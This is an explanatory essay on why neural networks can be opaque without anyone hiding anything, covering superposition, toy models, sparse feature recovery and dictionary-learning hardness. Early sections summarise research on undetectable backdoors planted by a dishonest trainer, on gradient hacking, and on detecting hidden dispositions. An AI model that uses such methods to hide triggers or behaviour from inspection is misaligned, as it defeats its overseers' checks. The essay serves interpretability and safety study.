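# Superposition and distributed representations as sources of opacity without an adversary

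## What is the reply that a network can be unreadable although nobody hid anything?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Engineers choose its layout and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the program does. Anyone with a copy can look at those numbers, but looking at them explains almost nothing. Researchers call this opacity.

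The reply is that ordinary training can leave a network unreadable without anybody intending it. It responds to the argument that honest trainers hide nothing, so anyone who wants to understand an honestly trained network need not worry about what cryptographers proved in 2022, which is that a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour inside certain networks where no efficient test will find it.

### Neurons, weights and features

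A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum (a common choice turns every negative sum into zero). For a whole layer, this is $h = \phi(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the constants and $\phi$ the fixed function. The result $h$ is the layer's activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a vector, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with every input.

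Training usually starts from random weights. The loss $L$ measures the network's error on the training examples, and its gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and repeats this many times. No term in this rule favors weights that a person could understand.

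A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "is written in French". A network would be easier to read if each feature had its own neuron, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can't be counted on. Networks often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, which researchers then call polysemantic. A feature may instead lie along a feature direction, which is a combination of the layer's neurons, and its value is how far the activation extends in that direction. Superposition is when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions must overlap. It tends to occur when each feature is active on only a few inputs.

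Reading a network means using its weights and activations to explain what it does, or why, in terms a person can understand and check. Understanding how the network came to be that way is a separate task. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes "prediction opacity", which concerns the function that training produced, from "learning opacity", which concerns the training itself. The dispute here is mainly about prediction opacity, although some of the optimists' best evidence comes from the training.

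### What a dishonest trainer can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on ordinary cases by testing it on held-out applications, but these tests miss rare inputs. A dishonest company could exploit this by planting a backdoor. Using a secret key, it could then alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

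Their first theorem holds for any classifier, and for a tester who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. (A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) In their other main result, the tester has every weight and all the training data, and still no efficient method can tell a backdoored network from a clean one. This result covers only two types of network, both with a single hidden layer (the layer between input and output) whose weights stay at their random starting values. Like nearly all proofs in cryptography, these assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

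Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that the cascade of effects from layer to layer makes proofs about such networks much harder. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) have since proved a result for deep networks whose first layer is a frozen table of random numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ outputs. The remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances by much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

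This backdoor does the reverse of the bank's. The key holder can change any input a great deal and get almost the same output, which would help someone slip a forbidden item past a filter. The distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so when the compression is strong, even an observer with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart. The trainer's advantage in finding such pairs of inputs grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. In a small trial on a random first layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted change moved the layer's output by about $10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms without the key found no change that moved it by less than 0.03.

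Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a flaw in one of the two single-layer constructions of 2022, crediting the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Anybody can efficiently produce stronger manipulations than the key allows, so the key gives its owner no special power, although the backdoor remains undetectable.

Both papers assume a malicious trainer who departs from the honest procedure and keeps a key. In the results where the tester sees all the weights, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers that go into the network and runs the rest of the training as agreed.

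### The optimist's inference

Both theorems assume a dishonest trainer who holds a key, and ordinary training has neither. Ordinary training also does not reward concealment, because gradient descent changes a weight only according to its effect on the loss, and a structure that only confuses a reader does not lower the loss.

The post *gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, supports part of this. Gradient hacking is the idea that part of a network might steer training to protect itself. Genetic algorithms accept any change that helps overall, so a part that does no useful work can survive if the whole network improves. Steepest descent leaves much less room for this. This is a good argument against self-protection, but it has little bearing on tangled computation that does useful work, which needs no protection from gradient descent.

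Some researchers who work on these theorems accept much of the optimist's case. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their cryptographic construction. They also note that someone examining an honestly trained model has the training data and the record of training, which may be enough to expose whatever the weights obscure.

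So the theorems do not show that ordinary training hides anything. But it does not follow that a patient reader can understand an honestly trained network, as many optimists want to conclude. The reply is an objection to this further conclusion.

### Unreadable without intent

Obfuscation means deliberately rewriting a program so that it works as before but nobody can efficiently recover how it works. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) founded its theory and proved that its most ambitious version is impossible, because the source code of some programs can be recovered from any working copy. But their opening supports the reply. They write that any programmer knows that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and that keeping a program out of that state takes hard work. The remark is an aside about code that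 people write. Still, software engineers do this work through comments, sensible names and tidy modules, and gradient descent has no counterpart to it.

Scholars of technology made a similar distinction before the backdoor theorems. Burrell (2016) traced opacity to three sources: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Only the first requires someone to hide something. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reproduces this classification. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls the opacity that comes with machine learning "standard opacity", and its author doubts that anyone can easily relieve it.

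Opacity that nobody intended can be called incidental opacity. Christiano and colleagues consider their own construction an unlikely product of training, but find it "much more plausible" that a trained model would end up obfuscated in an informal sense. They offer no proof of this judgement, but point to the continuing effort that researchers put into reverse engineering trained networks. The usual explanations are superposition and redundant computation, where several parts of a network can do the same job. Measurements confirm that superposition occurs without anyone planting it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates that in Pythia-70M, a small language model, the packing is densest in the early layers and then declines. The same methods found no superposition in compressed networks that had learned algorithmic tasks, so the effect depends on what a network has to learn.

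Better tools could remove this kind of opacity, or it could be a barrier like the ones cryptographers rely on. The theory of computation has two terms that mark the difference. A problem is worst-case hard if no efficient method solves every instance, and average-case hard if no efficient method solves typical instances drawn from a stated distribution.

The strong form of the reply requires average-case hardness, meaning that reading must be hard for the typical networks that training produces. Barak and colleagues mention classic theorems which show that no general method can answer certain questions about every program, but they call it "highly speculative" to infer that running a program is the only useful thing one can do with it. The same caution applies to networks, since it matters little that nobody could read some conceivable network if training never produces it. A weaker form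 of the reply needs no hardness theorem. It holds only that reading a network takes so much labour, and leaves so many gaps, that the absence of an adversary gives no assurance in practice.

The 2026 theorem gives the strong form of the reply some support. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that honest networks of the type they study also contain pairs of distinct inputs with nearly identical outputs that no efficient algorithm can find. Nobody planted those pairs. Under standard assumptions about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), they are hard to find because the first layer is random. But that layer is frozen, so gradient descent did not shape it, and a pair of colliding inputs is very different from a feature or a motive. The example shows that facts about a network can be out of reach with no adversary present, but it leaves open whether the facts that readers care about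 are among them.

### Four reading tasks

How much opacity matters depends on what a reader wants to find out. One example is the concept "French" in a language model that answers questions for a bank's customers.

1. **Checking for a named concept.** Does a given layer carry the information that a text is in French?
2. **Listing all features.** What does the layer represent altogether, with French as one entry among many that nobody named beforehand?
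3. **Explaining a mechanism.** By what steps does the network work out that a text is in French and then produce a reply in French?
4. **Ruling out a disposition.** Is there any French message, however odd, to which the model would respond by giving away another customer's details?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have ever occurred.

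Researchers usually check for a named concept with a linear probe. To check for French, they record activations on French and other texts and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes attempts to detect lying in language models by applying similar classifiers to the models' internals. A working probe tests only for the concept its designer chose, so it can miss a feature that nobody suspected. Even the result for French may be misleading, because a layer can carry information that the rest of the network never uses.

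Listing a network's features requires a method that works without labels. The main candidate is the sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), these autoencoders can be orders of magnitude larger than the language model they are meant to explain. Even a complete list would show only that a French direction exists, not which weights produce it or which later computations depend on it. Switching the direction off is the obvious way to test what depends on it, but the result can be hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that interference between overlapping features makes the effects of such interventions hard to predict. Another part of the network may also take over the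 direction's function.

An explanation of the French mechanism covers only the inputs the researcher studied, whereas ruling out a disposition requires a claim about all inputs. Christiano and colleagues give a small example of this gap, found by Thomas Read. One formula takes a string of bits and returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1. A longer formula agrees with it on every string except the one in which all the bits but the last are 1. With 30 bits there are over a billion strings, and a million random trials would have less than one chance in a thousand of hitting the exception. Watching individual gates for unusual signals does not help much either, since on random inputs each gate in the longer formula receives each possible pattern of signals at least an eighth of the time. Elementary algebra exposes the exception by rewriting the longer formula as "the last two bits are 1, or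 all bits but the last are 1", but researchers have no comparable algebra for a network with billions of weights.

An easier version of the fourth task is to check each input as it arrives and flag suspicious ones, rather than certify the model in advance. Christiano and colleagues show that this can be done efficiently for small decision trees, programs that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, because an unusually long chain of questions reveals the backdoor. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do this for general circuits. They note that the comparison with AI systems is limited, because the attacker in their game must work with a randomly drawn trigger, whereas a bad disposition that arose in training would have a trigger that depends on the architecture and the training data.

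## Why does ordinary training mix features together?

Mixing features often lowers the loss, as long as each feature is active on only a few inputs. Researchers have shown this in networks small enough to inspect completely. The evidence that large language models work the same way is good but indirect.

### A network with known features

In a real network nobody has the true list of features, so nobody can simply count whether a layer stores more of them than it has dimensions. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues got round this by building miniature networks and choosing the features themselves. The input is a list of $n$ feature values, $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$. The network squeezes it into a shorter list of $m$ numbers,

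$$h = Wf,$$

where column $W_i$ of the weight table is the direction of feature $i$. It then tries to rebuild the original list with

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The product $W^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along each feature's direction, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero.

The experiments had two controlled variables, sparsity and importance. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. A nonzero feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Importance, $I_i$, is the weight on errors in feature $i$ in the loss, which is $L = \sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$ averaged over the inputs.

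A network trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions stores more of them when each feature is active less often. When every feature is active on every input, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each, at right angles, and drops the other three. When each feature is inactive on 80% of inputs, it drops only the least important and stores the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair sharing a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. When each is inactive on 90% of inputs, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions follow the same pattern, and the less important features start sharing dimensions first.

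The ReLU makes the sharing possible. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without it, which stored the $m$ most important features and nothing else, however sparse the features were. The loss of that version behaves roughly like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the interference, which grows whenever stored directions overlap. Without a ReLU, interference always cancels the benefit of representing an extra feature. With a ReLU, much of the interference adds nothing to the loss. For example, when one feature is active and an inactive feature's direction points away from it, the inactive feature's readout is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct value.

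A slightly negative constant in $b$ does the same for small positive readouts. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, so one active feature gives each neighbour a false readout of about 0.31. A constant of $-0.31$ would remove that error but make the active feature's readout too low, and the trained networks compensate with longer feature directions. Larger layers have far more room, because a space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $m$.

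### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows how a layer can store more features than it has numbers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through it in full. Suppose a layer with a single number must record whether a message to a bank is in French ($f_1$) and whether it mentions a mortgage ($f_2$). Each value is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The layer stores them with opposite signs, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The readout is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for French and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for mortgages.

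| Message | Probability | $h$ | Readout (French, mortgage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 |
| French only | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Mortgage only | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0, 1 |
| French and mortgage | $p^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 |

The readouts are wrong only in the bottom row, where the two features cancel out and both readouts are 0. Each is then off by 1, so the average squared error is $p^2$ per feature, or $2p^2$ in total. Reserving the dimension for French and always reporting no mortgage would instead be wrong whenever a message mentions a mortgage, giving an average squared error of $p$.

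Sharing gives a lower loss than omission when $2p^2 < p$, that is, when $p$ is below one half. If French and mortgages each turn up in one message in a hundred, leaving mortgages out gives a loss of 0.01 and sharing gives 0.0002, a fiftieth as much. A network that dropped the mortgage feature could do slightly better by always reporting the average value $p$ instead of 0. This lowers its loss to $p(1-p)$ and the break-even point to one third, but it makes almost no difference for rare features. Sharing does better for these because it causes an error only when both features appear at once, while omission causes one every time the omitted feature appears.

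The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so the share of it that the ReLU readout fails to explain is

$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 1% at $p = 0.01$ and shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser.

A linear readout, meaning a multiple of $h$ plus a constant, cannot do this at any $p$. Let $v$ be the variance of one feature. The covariance of $f_1$ with $h$ is $v$ and the variance of $h$ is $2v$, so the best linear readout, $h/2 + p$, explains only $v^2/(v \cdot 2v) = 1/2$ of the variance of $f_1$. For rare features, it gives a French message a score of about one half and a mortgage message in English a score of about minus one half, when the right answers are 1 and 0. Sparsity makes both the errors and the feature less frequent, so the unexplained share stays at one half. A poor score on a linear test is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

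Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, the ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If two are fully active, each reads at half strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from no features being active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of ReLU readout can identify exactly which features are active if few enough are active at once and their directions are well spread.

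Whether sharing is better also depends on how much each feature matters. Suppose errors about mortgages count only $V$ times as much as errors about French, with $V$ below 1. Sharing then adds $(1+V)p^2$ to the loss and dropping the mortgage feature adds $Vp$, so sharing is better when $p < V/(1+V)$. For $V = 0.1$, each feature must be active on fewer than about 9% of inputs. As $p$ falls past this point, the best arrangement switches abruptly from dropping the mortgage feature to sharing, because no arrangement in between is better than both.

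Elhage and colleagues mapped these switches by experiment. They trained ten networks at each of many settings, varying the extra feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the other feature, and the share of inputs on which both features were active from 100% to 1%. They also calculated where the boundaries should fall by comparing three arrangements: keep one feature, keep the other, or store both with opposite signs. The experimental and calculated maps both show sharp boundaries, which they call a phase change, meaning only that the change is discontinuous.

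The map is missing a case. Shi and colleagues relay a comment by Tom McGrath, who calculated the loss exactly for a version without the constants $b$. When both features are important and often active, their weights can end up with the same sign, so the layer mixes up the two features.

### When sharing pays

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived an exact condition for a small network that computes something from its features instead of rebuilding them. The correct output is $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its importance. The network has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the total plus a constant. The fraction of a dimension that a feature receives is its capacity,

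$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, a dropped feature has 0, and each feature in a pair with opposite directions has one half. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent and that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Under these assumptions only one property of the distribution of feature values affects the best allocation, the fourth moment $k = E[x_i^4]$, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally extreme. For a bell curve, $k = 3$. If $k$ is 3 or less, a network with $D$ dimensions does best to give the $D$ most important features a full dimension each and drop the rest. If $k$ is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance lies in the band

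$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda,$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ depends on how many dimensions are available. Features above the band get a full dimension, and the network drops those below it.

Sparse features easily pass the threshold. A feature that equals $\pm 1/\sqrt{p}$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise zero has variance 1 and fourth moment $1/p$, so sharing becomes possible once $p$ is below one third. At $p = 0.01$ the band covers importances that differ by a factor of almost 50. Scherlis and colleagues explain that above the threshold, each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last, so it is better to spread capacity across features. Below it, each increase helps more than the last, so it is better to concentrate capacity on a few.

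This describes the best possible weights for one kind of small network, and gradient descent may not find them. Sharing neurons among features also doesn't help on every task. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a network did better than computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that the features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task had included a linear term and that the advantage disappeared without it, although they ran each experiment only once.

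Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the task without the linear term. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the other half. When they raised the exponent on the error from 2 to 4, so that large errors counted far more, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Squared error produced sharing when the network only had to store features, but not here, where it had to compute with them.

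Other small networks do learn shared computation by ordinary gradient descent. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on logical formulas built from terms such as "$x$ and $y$". The trained network assigns each term a small set of neurons and connects both inputs to all of them. Each neuron computes roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which is positive only when both inputs are true. Sets for different terms overlap, so a single neuron appears to respond to unrelated things. This structure emerged gradually from random starting weights, and accuracy broke down once the formulas grew too large for the sets to fit.

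Mixing does not always make a network unreadable. In the same work, Adler and colleagues read several of these networks completely, directly from the weights. But those networks were small, and most had a single hidden layer. In a large model, overlapping directions also produce weights that seem to connect two features but have no useful function. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these weights as a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general instead of on one example.

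### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several features, without superposition. If two features are stored along two neurons, one each, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. This mixing comes entirely from the choice of axes, because the directions are still at right angles and rotating them back separates the features again with nothing lost.

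In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect features to line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. You could apply any reversible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically with completely different axes. An activation function such as ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately, so there is some pressure for features to align with neurons in layers that use one.

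Mixing can also be an accident of the starting weights. Shi and colleagues summarize work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on this effect, called incidental polysemanticity, in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights can place several features close to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favors sparse activity can then keep them there. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

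Incidental polysemanticity qualifies the optimists' point that gradient descent does not build structures merely to confuse a reader. The point still holds, but training may fail to separate features that the random initialization happened to mix.

The causes call for different remedies. Finding the right rotation can undo a rotated arrangement, and a different starting point or penalty might prevent accidental mixing. But when there are more features than axes, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Counting mixed neurons can't distinguish these cases. For instance, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% most active neurons in the language model GPT-2 for the two classes of a standard dataset, IMDB, and found an overlap of more than 60%. This shows that single neurons do not map neatly onto single classes, but not whether the layer had more features than axes.

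Some apparent mixing may not involve unrelated features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may contain the same word in different senses. For example, a neuron that fires for "bank" in messages about rivers and about loans might just be detecting the word.

### Evidence from language models

For large models, some of the most specific evidence comes from how the loss falls as their layers gain dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a close variant of the 2022 toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Under strong decay, the network stored only the most frequent features,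 which is weak superposition. When they reversed the decay so that it pushed every feature direction towards length 1, the network stored all the features along overlapping directions, which is strong superposition.

The loss depends on the network's width $m$ differently in the two regimes. Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network has dropped and is proportional to their total frequency. If the frequency of the feature ranked $i$ falls as $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so the loss falls as $1/m$ over a wide range of frequency patterns, but not when frequencies drop off very steeply.

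Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and studied the final weight matrix, which turns the model's activations into a prediction of the next token. The tokens' directions overlapped as strong superposition requires. The fitted exponent for width was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, so doubling the width would cut a loss that follows this law to about 53% of its value, compared with 50% under an exact $1/m$ law. The frequency of the $i$-th most common token is roughly proportional to $1/i$, and weak superposition predicts only a very slow improvement with width for such frequencies. The measured exponent is therefore much closer to the strong-superposition prediction of 1, although 1 lies outside the stated margin.

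In the toy model, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss at the same width. If large models behave the same way, a developer who trained against feature mixing to make a model easier to read would also make it perform worse.

The matching exponent does not show that interference is the cause, because other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size. Some overlap among token directions was also certain before anyone measured it, because more than 50,000 tokens cannot fit at right angles into a few thousand dimensions. Overlap in the final layer does not show how the middle layers store a concept such as "is written in French", let alone a motive. The estimate for Pythia-70M does come from inside the layers, but it covers a single small model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism remains to be established, and suggest testing whether interference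 predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

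## Can mixed features be separated again, in theory?

In principle, a reader can often separate mixed features if few are active at once and their directions are known. Finding unknown directions is harder, and the theorems that guarantee success assume tidier data than a trained network is likely to produce. Even with every direction, the reader would still have to explain what the network computes with the features, and a complete explanation could be extremely long.

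### Reading features when the directions are known

Suppose a layer with $m$ neurons stores $n$ features as $h = Wf$, at most $k$ of them are active on any input, and $W$ is known. The simplest way to recover a feature is a linear readout, which multiplies each number in $h$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough for one fixed readout per feature to recover that feature to within an error $\epsilon$ on every such input. It also proves that the width must be at least of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$.

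The square comes from the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. Every other active feature adds an error to the readout for French, equal to its overlap with the French direction. To keep the sum of $k$ such errors below $\epsilon$, each must be smaller than $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in $m$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$, so $m$ has to be about $k^2/\epsilon^2$. The factor $\log n$ appears because every pair of the $n$ features must have an overlap this small.

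Choosing better directions does not help much. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have high rank, but the matrix of overlaps between readouts and feature directions has rank at most $m$. If the layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes. Garg and colleagues used a theorem about graphs to show that some feature then has interference from at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of these push its readout the same way, and an input that activates those $k$ produces a wrong reading. Adding a constant and an activation function to the readout barely changes the bound.

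A method that adapts to each input can recover the features from a much narrower layer. One such method picks the feature list $f'$ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that satisfy $Wf' = h$, which a computer can find efficiently. Garg and colleagues recall a classic result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For suitable directions, a width of order $k\log(n/k)$ is enough for this method to recover every list with at most $k$ active features exactly. Random directions are very likely to be suitable.

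Linear readouts also need less width if they only have to work on typical inputs. Vompa's preprint *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (2026) treats the directions as random and fixes the set of active features in advance. The errors then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, and a width of order $k \log n$ is enough.

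The table gives widths for a million features. The error limit is one half, which is just small enough to separate a feature at 1 from a feature at 0, and the linear columns allow a 1% chance of failure.

| Active features $k$ | Linear readout, every input | Linear readout, typical inputs | Sparse optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,450 | 765 | 61 |
| 20 | 103,000 | 3,060 | 216 |
| 80 | 1,650,000 | 12,200 | 755 |

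The figures for every input come from a construction by Garg and colleagues with $m = \frac{2k^2}{\epsilon^2}(2\ln n + \ln 100)$ neurons. That many is sufficient, but a better construction might need fewer. With 80 active features, the construction is useless because it needs more neurons than there are features. The figures for typical inputs come from Vompa's formula without noise, $m = \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln(200n)$. The sparse-optimisation column is $k\ln(n/k)$, which omits a constant that the theorem does not specify, so real widths would be several times larger.

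Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for a readout followed by a ReLU. This readout can identify up to about $m/\log n$ active features if they are chosen at random, but only about $\sqrt m$ if it has to work for every combination.

The gap matters for the four reading tasks. A reader who checks for French on ordinary messages needs only the guarantee for typical inputs. Ruling out a disposition requires a stronger guarantee, because odd messages may combine features in ways that a linear readout gets wrong. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of an unusual combination. Vompa also points out that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, can do adaptive decoding, so a model could store features too densely for a linear readout to recover. Vompa does not show that trained models do this.

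Even a perfect readout can mislead a reader about where a feature is stored. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each feature's readout is at right angles to the other feature's direction, so both readings are exact. In a more extreme example, all the feature directions are nearly parallel, and each feature's readout is almost at right angles to its own direction. This extreme case can't occur if every direction and every readout has length 1. Without such a restriction, someone who can read the feature "French" may still not know which direction to switch off.

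### Finding the directions

In a trained network, $W$ is unknown. Researchers call a list of feature directions a dictionary, and dictionary learning is the task of finding one from activations alone. Sparse autoencoders attempt this in practice.

Separating mixed features is intractable in the worst case. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the dictionary that represents given data as sparsely as possible is NP-hard, so most experts believe that no efficient method can solve every case. The problem stays NP-hard even when the dictionary has only as many directions as the data has dimensions. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, no efficient method can guarantee a result within even a large factor of the best possible sparsity. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*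 (2015) proves that finding a near-optimal fit is NP-hard even with just two directions, only one of which is active in each data point.

These proofs rely on specially built data. Tillmann starts from the problem of making a table of numbers as sparse as possible, which encodes a problem about dividing a graph in two, and uses the table as the data. Those numbers don't come from adding up a few features.

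Data that do come from random sparse features are much easier to separate. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives an algorithm that finds the directions in polynomial time, even when there are more features than dimensions. The algorithm first compares activations in pairs. The inner product of two activations is usually well away from zero if they share a feature, but stays near zero if they don't, because it is then a sum of small overlaps that mostly cancel. The algorithm links the pairs that seem to share a feature, so the activations containing a given feature form a large cluster. These clusters overlap because each activation belongs to $k$ of them, and the algorithm separates them by comparing three or more activations at a time. Inside the French cluster, the activations vary most along the French direction, so the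 algorithm can compute that direction.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The directions must overlap little. The sets of active features must be close to random, though some correlation is allowed. An active feature's value must average zero but never be close to zero, as when it is always 1 or −1. And $k$ must be below a small constant times $\sqrt m/(\mu\log m)$, where $\mu$ measures how much the directions overlap. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, $\sqrt m/\log m$ is less than eight, so the theorem would cover only a handful of active features.

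Later algorithms raised this limit. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014), in *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning*, allowed $k$ to be nearly proportional to $m$, but their algorithm's running time grows slightly faster than any polynomial. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, handled nearly proportional $k$ in polynomial time, also for random sparse data.

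### Which case does a trained network resemble?

The NP-hardness proofs are weak evidence that a network's features are hard to find, because they rely on inputs constructed to encode graph problems, and nobody constructs a network's activations that way. The proofs establish worst-case hardness, but the stronger claim that features are hard to recover in typical cases requires average-case hardness. For sparse features combined at random, the polynomial-time algorithms are evidence against that claim, so superposition alone does not hide features the way encryption hides a message.

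But the features in a trained network are not combined at random. "Christmas" and "December" tend to appear together, and networks may store such features along similar directions. Some features are far more common than others, and their values may have a nonzero average or come close to zero. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that language models store some quantities along curves or in several dimensions at once, which a dictionary of single directions does not capture. They conclude that a recovery theorem applies to real activations only if its assumptions hold, or if a stronger version of the theorem allows for the ways they fail.

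*Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) studies a case closer to this one, in which an adversary decides which features appear together in most of the data and only a small fraction contains random combinations. The algorithm still finds the directions in polynomial time, for $k$ up to roughly $\sqrt m$. So correlations between features do not by themselves make the problem hard, as long as enough random combinations also occur.

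Ignoring running time, the data are enough to determine the dictionary if every three features appear together in at least a small share of the samples. In one constructed example, every two features appear together but not every three, and the data leave the dictionary undetermined. No method can recover the direction of a feature that is active in very few samples.

The condition on triples is hard to meet at the scale of a language model. A million features form about $1.7\times10^{17}$ triples, and an activation with 20 active features contains 1,140 of them. Covering every triple once would therefore take at least $1.5\times10^{14}$ activations, and some triples would never occur in any natural text. "Polynomial" here means only that the required resources grow at a manageable rate, and the amount needed may still be far too large in practice.

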